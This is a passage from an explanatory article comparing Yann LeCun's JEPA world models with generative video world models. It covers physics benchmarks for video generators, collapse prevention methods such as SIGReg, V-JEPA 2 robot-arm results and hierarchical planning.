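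That finding supports LeCun, but the test had faults. When Rädsch and colleagues checked its 198 test videos, they found unclear descriptions in 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. After they corrected these and changed the scoring, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six generators, and another fell from fourth to last. Comparison with a single film also brings back the problem of the ball, because a generator that sends it right loses marks if the real ball went left, even though either was possible. Clear descriptions and controlled experiments make this less likely but don't rule it out.

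Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid the need for a film by measuring whether a generated video obeys a known law. They chose relationships in which unknown quantities cancel out. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed $v$ under gravity $g$ reaches a height $H = v^2/4g$ and lands at a distance $R = v^2/g$, so

$$\frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

whatever its speed. Software can track the ball and check the ratio in pixels, without knowing how large the scene is or how strong gravity is meant to be. Other tasks compare the swings of two pendulums, or check that a rolling wheel turns at the right rate for the distance it covers.

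The test has 40 such tasks, from optics to melting ice, and eight generators each made four videos per task. Physical accuracy counts for 85% of the score. The other 15% depends on whether objects persist and the video is coherent, and a video that does badly on this gets no credit for its physics. The best generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. MiniMax H3 scored 54.9, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super 42.5, and the weakest, CogVideoX1.5, 18.8.

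All eight generators scored at least 93 on connected vessels, in which water settles at the same level. Free fall was much harder. A falling object should cover four times the distance in twice the time. The videos looked coherent, but the average score was only 26.6, and up to 15 of those points were for coherence. With electrically charged spheres that should push each other apart, two generators scored over 97 and the other six no more than 15. Some of those videos contained extra spheres. On a collision between objects of equal mass, which is closer to what a robot has to deal with, no generator scored above 27.

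One good result can mislead, as tests with melting ice show. When a floating ice cube melts, the water level stays the same, because the ice had already displaced its own weight of water. If the cube contains a stone, the level falls, because the stone sinks and then displaces only its own volume. Seedance scored 95.6 on the plain ice cube but 15 on the one with the stone, where it got no credit for physics. It may have learned something about floating ice, or it may just tend to keep water levels constant, which is correct for the plain cube.

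The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of staging an experiment. On the hardest tasks, only 57% of videos were coherent enough for their physics to count. The measuring software gave animations with correct physics an average of 97.5, so it works well under ideal conditions, but it is less reliable on generated videos. Gao and colleagues found that its rankings matched those of human judges on 52% of pairs of videos, counting ties. The judges agreed with one another on only 57%, which makes the software look better but also shows how hard such videos are to judge by eye. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) try to make human judgement more dependable by splitting 13 physical laws into questions about what a viewer can see.

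These results show that the video generators of 2026 don't reliably follow simple physical laws, and that how realistic a video looks is a poor guide to whether its physics is correct. They don't rule out that generative training can teach physics. *Apple-π* (2026) treats it as an open question whether video models learn the laws or repeat familiar patterns, and the large differences between generators suggest that design and data matter a great deal. The results also don't show that a JEPA would do better. A JEPA doesn't produce video, so it has to be tested in other ways, such as checking whether it can detect an impossible event.

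Relying on these tests is also difficult for LeCun, because he says that a useful model can ignore most details. Few people could throw a ball and say whether its height was a quarter of its range, and a robot that loads a dishwasher may not need to know that either. The better test is whether a model's predictions lead to better decisions, and some makers of generative world models have begun to run it.

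### Generative world models

A generator that turns a sentence into a finished video gives the viewer no way to intervene, so it can't show what a given action would lead to. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* reports that a group including researchers from Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator, excludes such systems from its definition of a world model for this reason. LeCun agrees with the group on this, but unlike the group, he also rejects generators that respond to a user's actions, which several companies and institutes now make.

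Google DeepMind's Genie began as a way to learn actions from video that had no record of them. The first version, which Jake Bruce and colleagues described in 2024, was trained on 30,000 hours of footage of two-dimensional video games. One part turned frames into tokens. Another summarised the change between consecutive frames with one of eight codes. Because there were so few codes, they came to stand for actions like moving left or jumping. A third part learned to predict the next frame's tokens from the earlier ones and a code. A player could then control a game by choosing the codes, with the network predicting each frame. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, creates a realistic scene from a written description and redraws it 24 times a second as the user moves around. The scene stayed consistent for a few minutes.

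Nvidia aims its Cosmos models at companies that build robots and cars. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents Cosmos-Predict2.5, which was trained on 200 million video clips and can generate video from text, a picture or another video. It uses a close relative of diffusion called flow matching, in which the network learns which way to move each number to turn noise into a plausible video. Developers can use the generated videos as extra training data or to test a robot's controller before using it on a real robot. Cosmos 3 has since replaced Cosmos-Predict2.5, and its largest version is the one that scored 42.5 in the physics test. That version scored 98 on objects sliding down a slope and 0 on the reflection of light, so how far a developer can trust it depends heavily on the task.

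World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, makes Marble, which turns a description, photograph or video into a three-dimensional scene. Marble can store the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It has to generate the parts that a photograph does not show, but it does so only once, so a user who turns away and back sees the same wall. The stored scene contains little information about what would happen if somebody pushed a table in it. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy World Labs in September 2026.

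PAN, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is the closest of these rivals to LeCun's own design, because it also predicts in a representation space. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PAN*, explain how the first version works:

1. An encoder turns the latest stretch of video into a representation.
2. The user, or another AI system, describes an action in words, such as opening an oven and putting a bowl in it.
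3. A language model with vision combines the representation, the action and the history so far, and predicts the representation of what comes next.
4. A diffusion model draws that prediction as the next stretch of video, which goes back to the encoder for the following step.

During training, the system compares the video it has drawn with the real one. A JEPA has no fourth step and compares representations only.

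Liu and colleagues also tested whether PAN could help another AI system make decisions. The system proposed actions for tabletop and robot-arm tasks, PAN predicted the result of each, and the system chose the action that seemed to bring it closest to its goal. Its success rate was 26.7% higher on open-ended tasks and 23.4% higher on more structured ones than when it worked alone. Other world models gave inconsistent results, and some made the system's decisions worse. These findings are good evidence that generated video can be useful for planning, which LeCun's position makes unlikely. They are also good evidence for his warning that realistic video can be wrong about what matters, and they come from researchers who disagree with him.

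PAN has limits that matter for robots. Users give it actions in words, which can't specify how hard each motor should turn. Over many steps, objects in its videos may appear from nowhere or change. Some of its behavior also comes from Wan 2.1, a video generator built to make videos that look good.

### Xing's argument for drawing the prediction

Eric Xing, the university's president and leader of the PAN project, agrees with LeCun that text is not enough. When his institute released PAN 2 on 11 November 2026, he compared learning practical skills from text to learning to swim from theory, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. PAN 2 keeps the same basic architecture, and anyone may download and adapt it. Xing disagrees with LeCun about how a world model should check its predictions.

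If a network compares only its own representations, Xing argues, it can score well by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, including things that matter. In the extreme case it gives every scene the same representation and is never wrong, which is the collapse that JEPA's designers have to prevent by other means. Drawing the prediction and comparing it with the real video ties the representation to something outside the network. His group supports this with an inequality:

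$$\text{error in the representation} \le \text{error in the picture} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is small if drawing a representation and then encoding the drawing gives back nearly the same representation. In that case, a model that draws the future accurately also predicts its representation accurately, as long as the encoder doesn't exaggerate small differences between pictures. But a model can predict the representation perfectly and still miss something the representation leaves out.

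LeCun could accept the inequality and still argue that it doesn't weaken his case. A JEPA is meant to leave details out, so a model that predicts a bottle's fall but ignores the droplets has a small error in the representation and a large one in the picture. The inequality also guarantees least when the future is uncertain, because no model can then draw it accurately, and a large error in the picture guarantees nothing. But the inequality does identify a risk for JEPA. Training doesn't specify that a crack in a cup matters and droplets don't, so the encoder may ignore the crack too, and the training penalty won't reveal the mistake. A model that draws the picture would be penalized for missing the crack, but only slightly, because a crack covers so few pixels.

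Liu and colleagues respond to the charge that drawing every detail is wasteful. PAN draws each stretch of video with access to only a noisy version of the previous one. The noise hides fine texture but leaves the positions of objects visible, which encourages the model to preserve what lasts and generate the rest afresh. The researchers point out that the methods for preventing collapse have drawbacks too, since they need careful tuning.

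Their own system is a weaker test of Xing's argument than it appears. Xing argues that drawing forces the encoder to keep everything relevant, but Liu and colleagues took PAN's encoder from an existing model and kept it fixed during training, so errors in the drawings could not change it. The first PAN shows that a network can learn to draw useful predictions from an existing representation. Whether drawing produces better representations than LeCun's method still needs to be tested, ideally by training two otherwise identical networks on the same video, one with each method.

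LeCun's approach has a version of the blur problem, because the derivation applies to any list of numbers, including a representation. If a JEPA predicts a single representation with squared error, and the ball may go left or right, its best prediction is the average of the two representations. Ignoring detail doesn't solve this, because a planner needs the ball's direction. An abstract space removes the uncertainty about the droplets, but a JEPA also needs some way of representing several futures to handle the uncertainty that remains.

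## How JEPA predicts a scene without drawing it

Unlike a network that predicts pixels, a JEPA produces its own target representations, so it can lower its error by making them easier to predict as well as by predicting better. This lets it ignore the droplets from a falling bottle, but can also make training fail badly.

### One training step

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how Meta trained its main JEPA for video. For a clip of 16 frames, each 256 pixels square, one step works like this:

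1. The program cuts the clip into 2,048 patches, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels in two consecutive frames, and removes some of them. If a ball rolls behind a chair, the missing patches may include the ones where it comes out.
2. A network called the encoder turns each remaining patch into a representation.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these representations with markers for the positions of the missing patches, and guesses the representation of each missing patch.
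4. A second encoder, the target encoder, receives the whole clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have guessed.
5. The training procedure measures the difference and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \right\|_1$$

where $y$ is the whole clip, $x$ is what remains after the removal, $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, $\Delta$ marks the missing positions and $E_{\bar\theta}$ is the target encoder. The bars with the small 1 mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.7) and the target is (0.5, 0.6), the error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the target as fixed and changes only the other two networks.

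This process never produces an image. To test what the encoder has learned, researchers freeze it and train a small network, again called a probe, to identify the action or object from the encoder's representations alone.

These representations, which LeCun calls abstract, are almost as large as the patches they describe. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder turns a patch of 1,536 brightness values into 1,408 numbers. That is enough room to keep nearly everything, so the encoder's training determines what it leaves out.

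The predictor also makes only one guess for each missing patch, so it still can't predict both outcomes when a ball may go left or right. *VJEPA* (2026), which presents a different system from Meta's despite the name, points out this limitation in V-JEPA and proposes predicting a probability distribution instead. LeCun's 2022 plan for JEPA included something similar. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) added it in November to I-JEPA, the version for still images, but V-JEPA 2 and its successor don't use it.

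### Collapse

Suppose the encoder gives every clip the representation (0, 0), and the predictor always guesses (0, 0):

- Falling bottle: guess (0, 0), target (0, 0), error 0.
- Barking dog: guess (0, 0), target (0, 0), error 0.

This network has the lowest possible error, but it can't tell a bottle from a dog. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial version of this failure, in which the representations differ, but only in a few directions. A representation of a thousand numbers may then contain no more information than one of ten.

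I-JEPA and the V-JEPA models avoid collapse by making the target encoder a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After every step, each of its parameters moves a little towards the corresponding parameter of the encoder:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

If $m$ is 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way toward the other encoder at each step. This slow update and the stop-gradient usually keep the two encoders from giving the same constant output for every input. But that output would still have zero error, and Balestriero and LeCun complain that such methods lack guarantees and need careful tuning.

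A moving target also makes the training error hard to interpret. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues the training of V-JEPA 2.1 on surgical video, warns that the error can fall without the representations becoming more useful. Researchers have to train probes to check whether the representations have improved.

### Spreading the representations out

The other remedy is to penalise representations that are too much alike. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun proposed in 2021, penalises the network if any number in the representation varies too little from one example to the next, which rules out the constant answer. It also penalises correlations between the numbers, so the network can't meet the first requirement by repeating one useful number.

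These checks can still miss odd arrangements. Balestriero and LeCun construct an X-shaped cloud of points in which both coordinates vary by the right amount and are uncorrelated, even though the points lie on two lines. Their own method, SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), compares the whole cloud of representations with an *isotropic Gaussian*, a round cloud that follows the same bell curve in every direction.

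Checking the shape of a cloud in a thousand dimensions directly would take too much computation, so SIGReg checks it along random directions, 256 by default in the published code. It projects all the representations in a batch onto each direction, which gives one number per example. It then measures how far those numbers are from a standard bell curve and averages the results. This works because a cloud is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve. SIGReg checks only some directions, but it picks new ones at each training step, and as few as 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

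For one direction, with projected values $u_1, \dots, u_N$, the mismatch is

$$T = N \int \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{itu_j} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

The sum averages a wave of frequency $t$ over the data, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the average that a perfect bell curve would give. Two distributions are the same if these averages agree at every frequency. The weight $w$ reduces the influence of high frequencies. With the weights in the published code, the score is about 105 in every direction when all 256 representations in a batch have collapsed to zero, compared with an average of about 1 for 256 values drawn from a bell curve.

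The complete objective is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \cdot \text{SIGReg}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a misshapen cloud costs compared with a bad prediction. (Balestriero and LeCun also multiply the prediction loss by $1-\lambda$, which expresses the same trade-off.) There is no need for a slowly moving copy, and they report that the training loss is now a good guide to how well probes will do. *LeVJEPA* (2026) applies the approach to video.

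They chose a Gaussian because they could prove that it minimises the worst-case error of simple predictors trained on the representations for tasks not known in advance. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the method and the goal. They find that SIGReg doesn't produce an isotropic (perfectly round) Gaussian in practice. They also show that SIGReg conflicts with the prediction loss, which links the length of a representation to its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Their replacement controls length and direction separately and matches LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. JEPA needs some way to prevent collapse, but an isotropic Gaussian may not be the right target.

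### V-JEPA 2 and its successor

The V-JEPA line began at Meta, before AMI existed. I-JEPA appeared in 2023, followed by the first V-JEPA in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) and V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) also came from Meta's laboratory, although LeCun is one of its authors.

V-JEPA 2 learned from 22 million samples. About a million were photographs, and the rest were videos, nearly all from YouTube, totaling more than a million hours. For V-JEPA 2.1, the researchers increased the number of photographs to 142 million and doubled the size of the largest encoder.

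| | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 22 million | 163 million |
| Parameters in the largest encoder | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Recognising hand movements (Something-Something v2) | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Anticipating kitchen actions (Epic-Kitchens-100) | 39.7% | 40.8% |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 85.1% | 85.5% |

V-JEPA models recognise movement well. The Something-Something v2 benchmark consists of short clips of people doing things such as pushing an object from left to right, so a single frame often isn't enough to recognise the action. The first V-JEPA scored 74.3%, while InternVideo2, the best rival video encoder that Assran and colleagues tested in the same way, scored 69.7%.

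In the kitchen test, a system gets a cooking video that stops one second before the next action and makes five guesses at what that action will be. V-JEPA 2 did better than PlausiVL, which is built on a language model, has eight times as many parameters, and had the right action among its guesses 27.6% of the time. This supports LeCun's view that a network learns things from video that a much larger language model doesn't supply. V-JEPA 2 still fails more often than it succeeds, and its accuracy falls when it predicts more than a second ahead.

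V-JEPA 2 does less well on photographs. SigLIP2, which learned from captioned images, scored 88.0% on ImageNet. Using eleven times as much training data as the first V-JEPA raised V-JEPA 2's average over six recognition tests by only one percentage point. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added another 1.5 points. The average was already about 84%, which left little room for improvement, but these results don't yet show the sort of gains from scale that made LLMs so successful.

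Mur-Labadia and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 could often recognise what was happening in a scene, but its representations contained surprisingly little easily readable information about where things were. A simple probe for labelling every part of a picture as wall, floor, chair and so on scored only 22.2 out of 100 with a 300-million-parameter encoder. The researchers suspected that the loss was the cause, because it applies only to the missing patches. The encoder was therefore not trained to describe each visible patch accurately, and could use the representations of those patches to store information about the clip as a whole.

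They tested this by also making the network predict the representations of visible patches. The score for labelling parts of a picture rose to 33.8, but accuracy at recognising movements fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several layers of the encoder restored most of the lost accuracy, and further changes and a larger encoder raised the labelling score to 47.9. V-JEPA 2 had represented the layout of the visible scene poorly because its loss did not reward encoding it, even though the layout was predictable and relevant.

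### Predictable is not the same as relevant

Assran and colleagues say that a JEPA concentrates on the predictable aspects of a scene and ignores the rest, which is an advantage over generative models when the unpredictable details don't matter. But a child running into the road is much harder to predict than the colour of the kerb, and matters far more.

In *H-JEPA*, published in October, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) from AMI and several research institutions directly tested what such a network keeps. They stacked as many as four JEPAs, with each level using its own representations and predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. Then they trained probes to recover facts about a simulated scene from each level. On their scale, an error of 0 means the probe recovered the fact exactly, and an error near 1 means it did no better than always guessing the average.

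In one simulation, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, swinging its legs many times while its position changes slowly. Probes could recover its position accurately at every level, but the pose of its legs became harder to recover at higher levels. In another, a dot moves through four rooms while a second dot wanders and occasionally jumps to a random place. The bottom level encoded both dots' positions, because the second dot moves smoothly between jumps. Higher levels predict further ahead, so a jump is more likely to fall within their range, and they gradually lost information about the second dot.

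This is what LeCun hopes a JEPA will do, and it happened without anyone labelling what was important. But the higher levels did little selective forgetting when the fastest part of a simulation changed less than twice as fast as the slowest. This happened in the manipulation tasks, which were pushing a T-shaped block and picking up a cube. Those tasks are closer to household work than walking through a maze is, because the hand and the object often move at similar speeds.

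In the maze, the network discarded the leg movements because they were fast. This helped because the robot only had to reach a place. If it had needed to put one foot on a button, the higher levels would have discarded the details of leg movement that the task required.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which this kind of failure happens. A small disc has to push small objects around a flat scene. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA trained from pixels with SIGReg, had succeeded in 98% of trials at pushing the large T-shaped block. In the new task it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials.

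Probes showed that the encoder had lost the positions of both the disc and the objects, so the planner couldn't use them. In the block task, a random action changed 0.64% of the picture in each prediction step, compared with 0.37% in the new task. An encoder could therefore leave out everything that moved with only a small increase in prediction error. SIGReg couldn't prevent this, because it requires the representations to vary but doesn't specify what they should vary with. An encoder can meet that requirement by describing the things that stay still, which are also the easiest to predict. Generative models also miss small objects that matter, and predicting representations evidently doesn't solve this by itself.

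Strohm and colleagues fixed the encoder by adding a small network during training, which was trained to predict the disc's action from the representations before and after a movement. The encoder then had to keep whatever the action changed, and probes could find the disc and the objects again. Success rose to 35%. Zhang and colleagues added a similar loss when they trained H-JEPA on videos of real robots.

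The repair is simple, but it requires a record of the actions, which robots and factories can supply but most internet video can't. This requirement weakens the idea that a JEPA can learn what matters just by watching, although it fits LeCun's definition of a world model, which includes actions.

### What the May 2026 proof covers

LeCun also has a theoretical argument that a JEPA can learn the structure of the world. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) describe a world by $N$ hidden quantities, written $z$, such as the position of a ball and the brightness of a lamp. A camera turns these quantities into a picture in some complicated way, and the encoder receives only the picture. They ask when the encoder's representation will recover the hidden quantities.

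They prove that it does so under these conditions:

- The hidden quantities vary independently, and each follows a bell curve.
- Between one view and the next, they all change by the same rule, $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, says how much carries over.
- The representation has exactly $N$ numbers and follows an isotropic Gaussian, as it would if SIGReg worked perfectly.
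- Training finds the representation with the smallest possible difference between consecutive views.

The representation is then $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The main idea of the proof is that distorting a quantity makes it less predictable. Any encoding of a hidden quantity can be split into a straight-line part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one view to the next, the straight-line part has a correlation of $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any quadratic or higher part therefore makes consecutive representations less alike, so the best encoder keeps only the straight-line part and undoes all the distortion the camera introduced.

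Because of the rotation, the encoder may store the sum and difference of the ball's position and the lamp's brightness, suitably scaled, instead of storing each as a separate number. This loses no information, and a probe trained on some labelled examples can separate the two again, but there may be no single number that represents the ball's position. *DSReg* (2026) tries to remove this limitation and recover the individual quantities.

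The rotation also limits a related theorem that planning with the representation gives the same plan as planning with the true quantities. The theorem holds only if rotating the representation never changes the score the planner gives an outcome, which *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes as a strong condition. For example, a rule against letting one particular part get too hot would not satisfy it.

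Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. It is much less clear how well the assumptions describe the real world. They also prove that the guarantee holds only for bell curves, among worlds where independent quantities change with random noise and keep the same overall distribution. The errors grow gradually as training falls further short of its goals, but that result still assumes bell curves.

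Their experiments show how much these conditions matter. With artificial data that met the conditions, they recovered up to 2,048 hidden quantities almost perfectly. They then trained encoders on pictures of a simulated arm with two joints. When they chose the joint angles at random to fit the theory, the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation. With recordings of the arm moving towards targets, the angles never explained more than 50%. When the paired pictures were only one frame apart, a probe could partly recover one joint angle but not the other.

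An arm reaching for something repeats certain movements and rarely makes others. The same is true of people in online videos and of power plants whose operators follow procedures. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through nearly random exploration, which is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory but not for a jet engine.

The theorem also doesn't support the claim that a JEPA drops what is unpredictable. All the hidden quantities share the same $\rho$, so none is easier to predict than another, and the encoder keeps them all, including the lamp. The theorem shows that a JEPA can preserve the structure of a simple world, which answers part of Eric Xing's worry that such networks will leave out things that matter. It doesn't explain what determines which details a JEPA would leave out of a complicated world.

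### Comparisons with pixel prediction

*EchoJEPA* (2026) tests LeCun's preference for predicting representations by training two networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. One predicted the representations of missing patches and the other predicted their pixels. The networks otherwise had the same design, the same 525,000 training videos and the same amount of computation. The network that predicted representations did 26.7% better at estimating how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and 45.1% better at recognising which view of the heart the video showed.

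This is strong evidence for LeCun's position, at least for ultrasound. Ultrasound images suit a JEPA particularly well because they are full of grainy speckle that nobody can predict in detail and that matters little for these two tasks. The difference might be smaller for clear video of a kitchen.

Studies of general video provide similar but less controlled evidence. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 with a pixel-predicting encoder and one other encoder, all of about 300 million parameters, and reports evidence in favour of predicting representations. But the encoders had learned from different data, which may explain part of the difference. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites an analysis by Alrasheed and colleagues in which video models that predict representations coped better than models that reconstruct pixels when images were damaged or partly hidden,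 as they might be when a robot's camera gets dirty.

Training a JEPA can still involve predicting pixels. In *Rethinking JEPA*, a paper from Apple, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train an encoder to predict missing pixels, then freeze it and use it as the target encoder for a second network. Because the target encoder stays fixed and a constant answer would not match its output, the method needs neither a slowly updated copy nor SIGReg. With the same amount of computation, the second network did better than V-JEPA 2 in tests with probes, even when the first encoder was small and weak.

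LeCun can point out that the network that did so well predicted representations. But those representations came from an encoder trained on pixels, the kind of training he tells other researchers to give up. The result suggests that pixel prediction can be a good way to start, and gives some support to Xing's argument for tying representations to the picture.

The pixel-predicting network in the heart study was trained with squared error, which produces blurry averages, rather than diffusion, which most video generators now use. The study therefore shows only that predicting representations can beat an old form of generative training. A comparison with a diffusion model trained on the same video would be a harder test, and more relevant to LeCun's dispute with the companies that build generative world models.

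## Planning with a world model, and the claim that it is safer

LeCun wants machines to use their predictions to decide what to do. In his April slides he contrasts two ways of building an *agent*, a system that acts to reach a goal. The first, which he calls System 1 after the psychologists' term for quick, habitual thinking, maps the present state straight to an action. He says it has "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he puts agents based on LLMs in this group. The second, System 2, uses a world model to predict the results of several possible actions and searches for those that accomplish the task. For example, a commuter uses System 1 to take the usual road to work, and System 2 to compare other routes after hearing that the bridge is closed.

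LeCun expects planning to let machines do new jobs without being trained for them. He also expects it to make the machines safe, because engineers can build prohibitions into the search. Researchers have tested the first idea on real robots, but the case for the second is still mostly theoretical.

### How the search works

In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, a photograph tells the robot what to achieve, such as a cup standing on a plate. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation $z_g$ and the current camera image into a representation $z_1$. The planner then looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

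$$\left\| P(a_1, \dots, a_T; z_1) - z_g \right\|_1$$

where $P$ gives the representation that the world model predicts after the last action. The bars again mean adding up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers.

Suppose a robot's hand and a cup are on a line, and the representation consists of their two positions. The hand is at 0 and the cup at −1, so $z_1$ is (0, −1). In the photograph both are at 1, so $z_g$ is (1, 1). At each step the hand can move one place left, move one place right or stay, and it picks up the cup as soon as it reaches it. Three steps allow 27 plans, including these:

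| Plan | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stay, stay | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Left, stay, right | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Left, right, right | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The planner picks the last one. If it had looked only one step ahead, it would have gone right, because going right lowers the distance from 3 to 2, while going left to fetch the cup raises it to 4.

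A real robot arm has too many possible actions to list, because each is described by seven numbers for the position, angle and grip of the hand. The planner starts with random candidates, predicts their outcomes, keeps the best and generates new ones close to those. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

### Tests on a robot arm

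Assran and colleagues kept the V-JEPA 2 encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with records of the hand's movements. The data had no labels for the tasks or for which attempts had succeeded. The researchers tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that did not appear in the videos, with ten trials per task in each. They gave the same kind of goal pictures to Octo, a VLA (a controller that maps images straight to movements) trained on more than a million recorded robot movements.

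| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for a system with so little robot experience, in rooms it had no data from, and it supports LeCun. But the system needed a lot of human help. For the placing tasks, the researchers supplied three pictures, showing the robot holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so people had already planned the order of the stages, such as fetching the cup first. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, which makes little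 sense unless the trials differed in difficulty.

The robot was also slow. It needed 16 seconds to choose each action, and no action could move the hand more than about 13 centimetres, so placing a cup took about five minutes of planning. The same method with Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidate actions, and it never placed an object. This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's view that generating every visual detail is a poor way to plan. But Cosmos's competitors ran the comparison, and they had to adapt Cosmos themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

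The need for a goal picture is a more basic limitation, because someone who wants a kitchen tidied usually has no photograph of the result. Strohm and colleagues added a small network that turns a sentence into a goal representation for their simulated disc. The disc reached the named zone in 84% of trials, compared with 100% when it had a picture. When it had to push an object there, a single sentence worked only about a fifth as often as a picture. Describing the push in stages helped considerably, but that again leaves some of the planning to a person.

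### Plans within plans

LeCun's answer is to plan at several levels, since people don't plan a trip as a sequence of muscle movements. In his slides, a traveller in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. At the top level, the first step is to get to the airport. The level below breaks that step into going down to the street and taking a taxi, and lower levels deal with obstacles on the way.

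*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, describes a two-level version for the same type of robot arm. The upper world model predicts over longer stretches of time, and each of its actions compresses a series of hand movements into four numbers. The upper planner finds a series of these actions that should lead to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the target for the lower planner, which works out the hand movements. Both plan again after every step.

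The researchers gave the robot one picture of the finished job and the final position of its hand. The single-level planner failed all 100 attempts to pick up and place a cup or a box, for the same reason the one-step planner in the example above would never fetch the cup. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with the cup and 60% of 50 with the box. Success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. The two-level system found the intermediate steps itself, whereas people had supplied them in the earlier experiment.

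Two VLAs from Physical Intelligence were tested on the same placing tasks. The better one, π0.5-DROID, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup, practically the same as the planner, and 36% with the box. The planner was trained on about a 77th as much robot data. But the VLAs were given their goals in words and had to infer where the object should go, while the planner could compare its predictions with an image of the goal. The VLAs' task was therefore somewhat different, and closer to what a customer would want. Octo, which was also given a goal image, never placed either object.

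H-JEPA, the stack of JEPAs from AMI and its partners, goes further by giving each level its own representation. In the simulated maze, a single-level planner brought the four-legged robot to its goal in 18% of trials, while a three-level planner did so in 73%, using less computation. When Zhang and colleagues made all the levels share one representation, the system succeeded only a little more than half as often as the three-level H-JEPA. But adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and adding a third made the system bad at pushing the T-shaped block, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to train that level properly.

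Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on real data using recordings of people steering robot arms, without running it on a robot. They had the planner propose a path for the hand and measured how closely it followed the path the person had chosen. Planning at two levels produced closer paths than planning at one. But a robot that follows a good path can still close its fingers too early, and because the plans were never carried out, the test couldn't show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say the next step is to test it on a physical robot.

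Extra levels help partly because they measure distance better. In a maze, a place just behind a wall may look close but be a long walk away. The lowest level of H-JEPA gave nearly the same distance to the goal from most places unless the robot was already near it, so the planner could not detect progress. At higher levels, the distance rose steadily along the corridors leading away from the goal.

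*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in planners that compare pictures patch by patch. Suppose a cup is in the first of five patches in a row, and the goal picture shows it in the fifth. Two patches differ, so the distance is 2. The distance is still 2 when the cup reaches the second, third or fourth patch, and drops to zero only when it reaches the fifth. *Slot-JEPA* instead measures how far the cup still has to travel, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This improved planning in simple flat worlds and on robot-arm tasks. A planner using the formula at the start of this section can therefore fail even with perfect predictions if the distance is a poor measure of progress.

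### Errors that grow with each prediction

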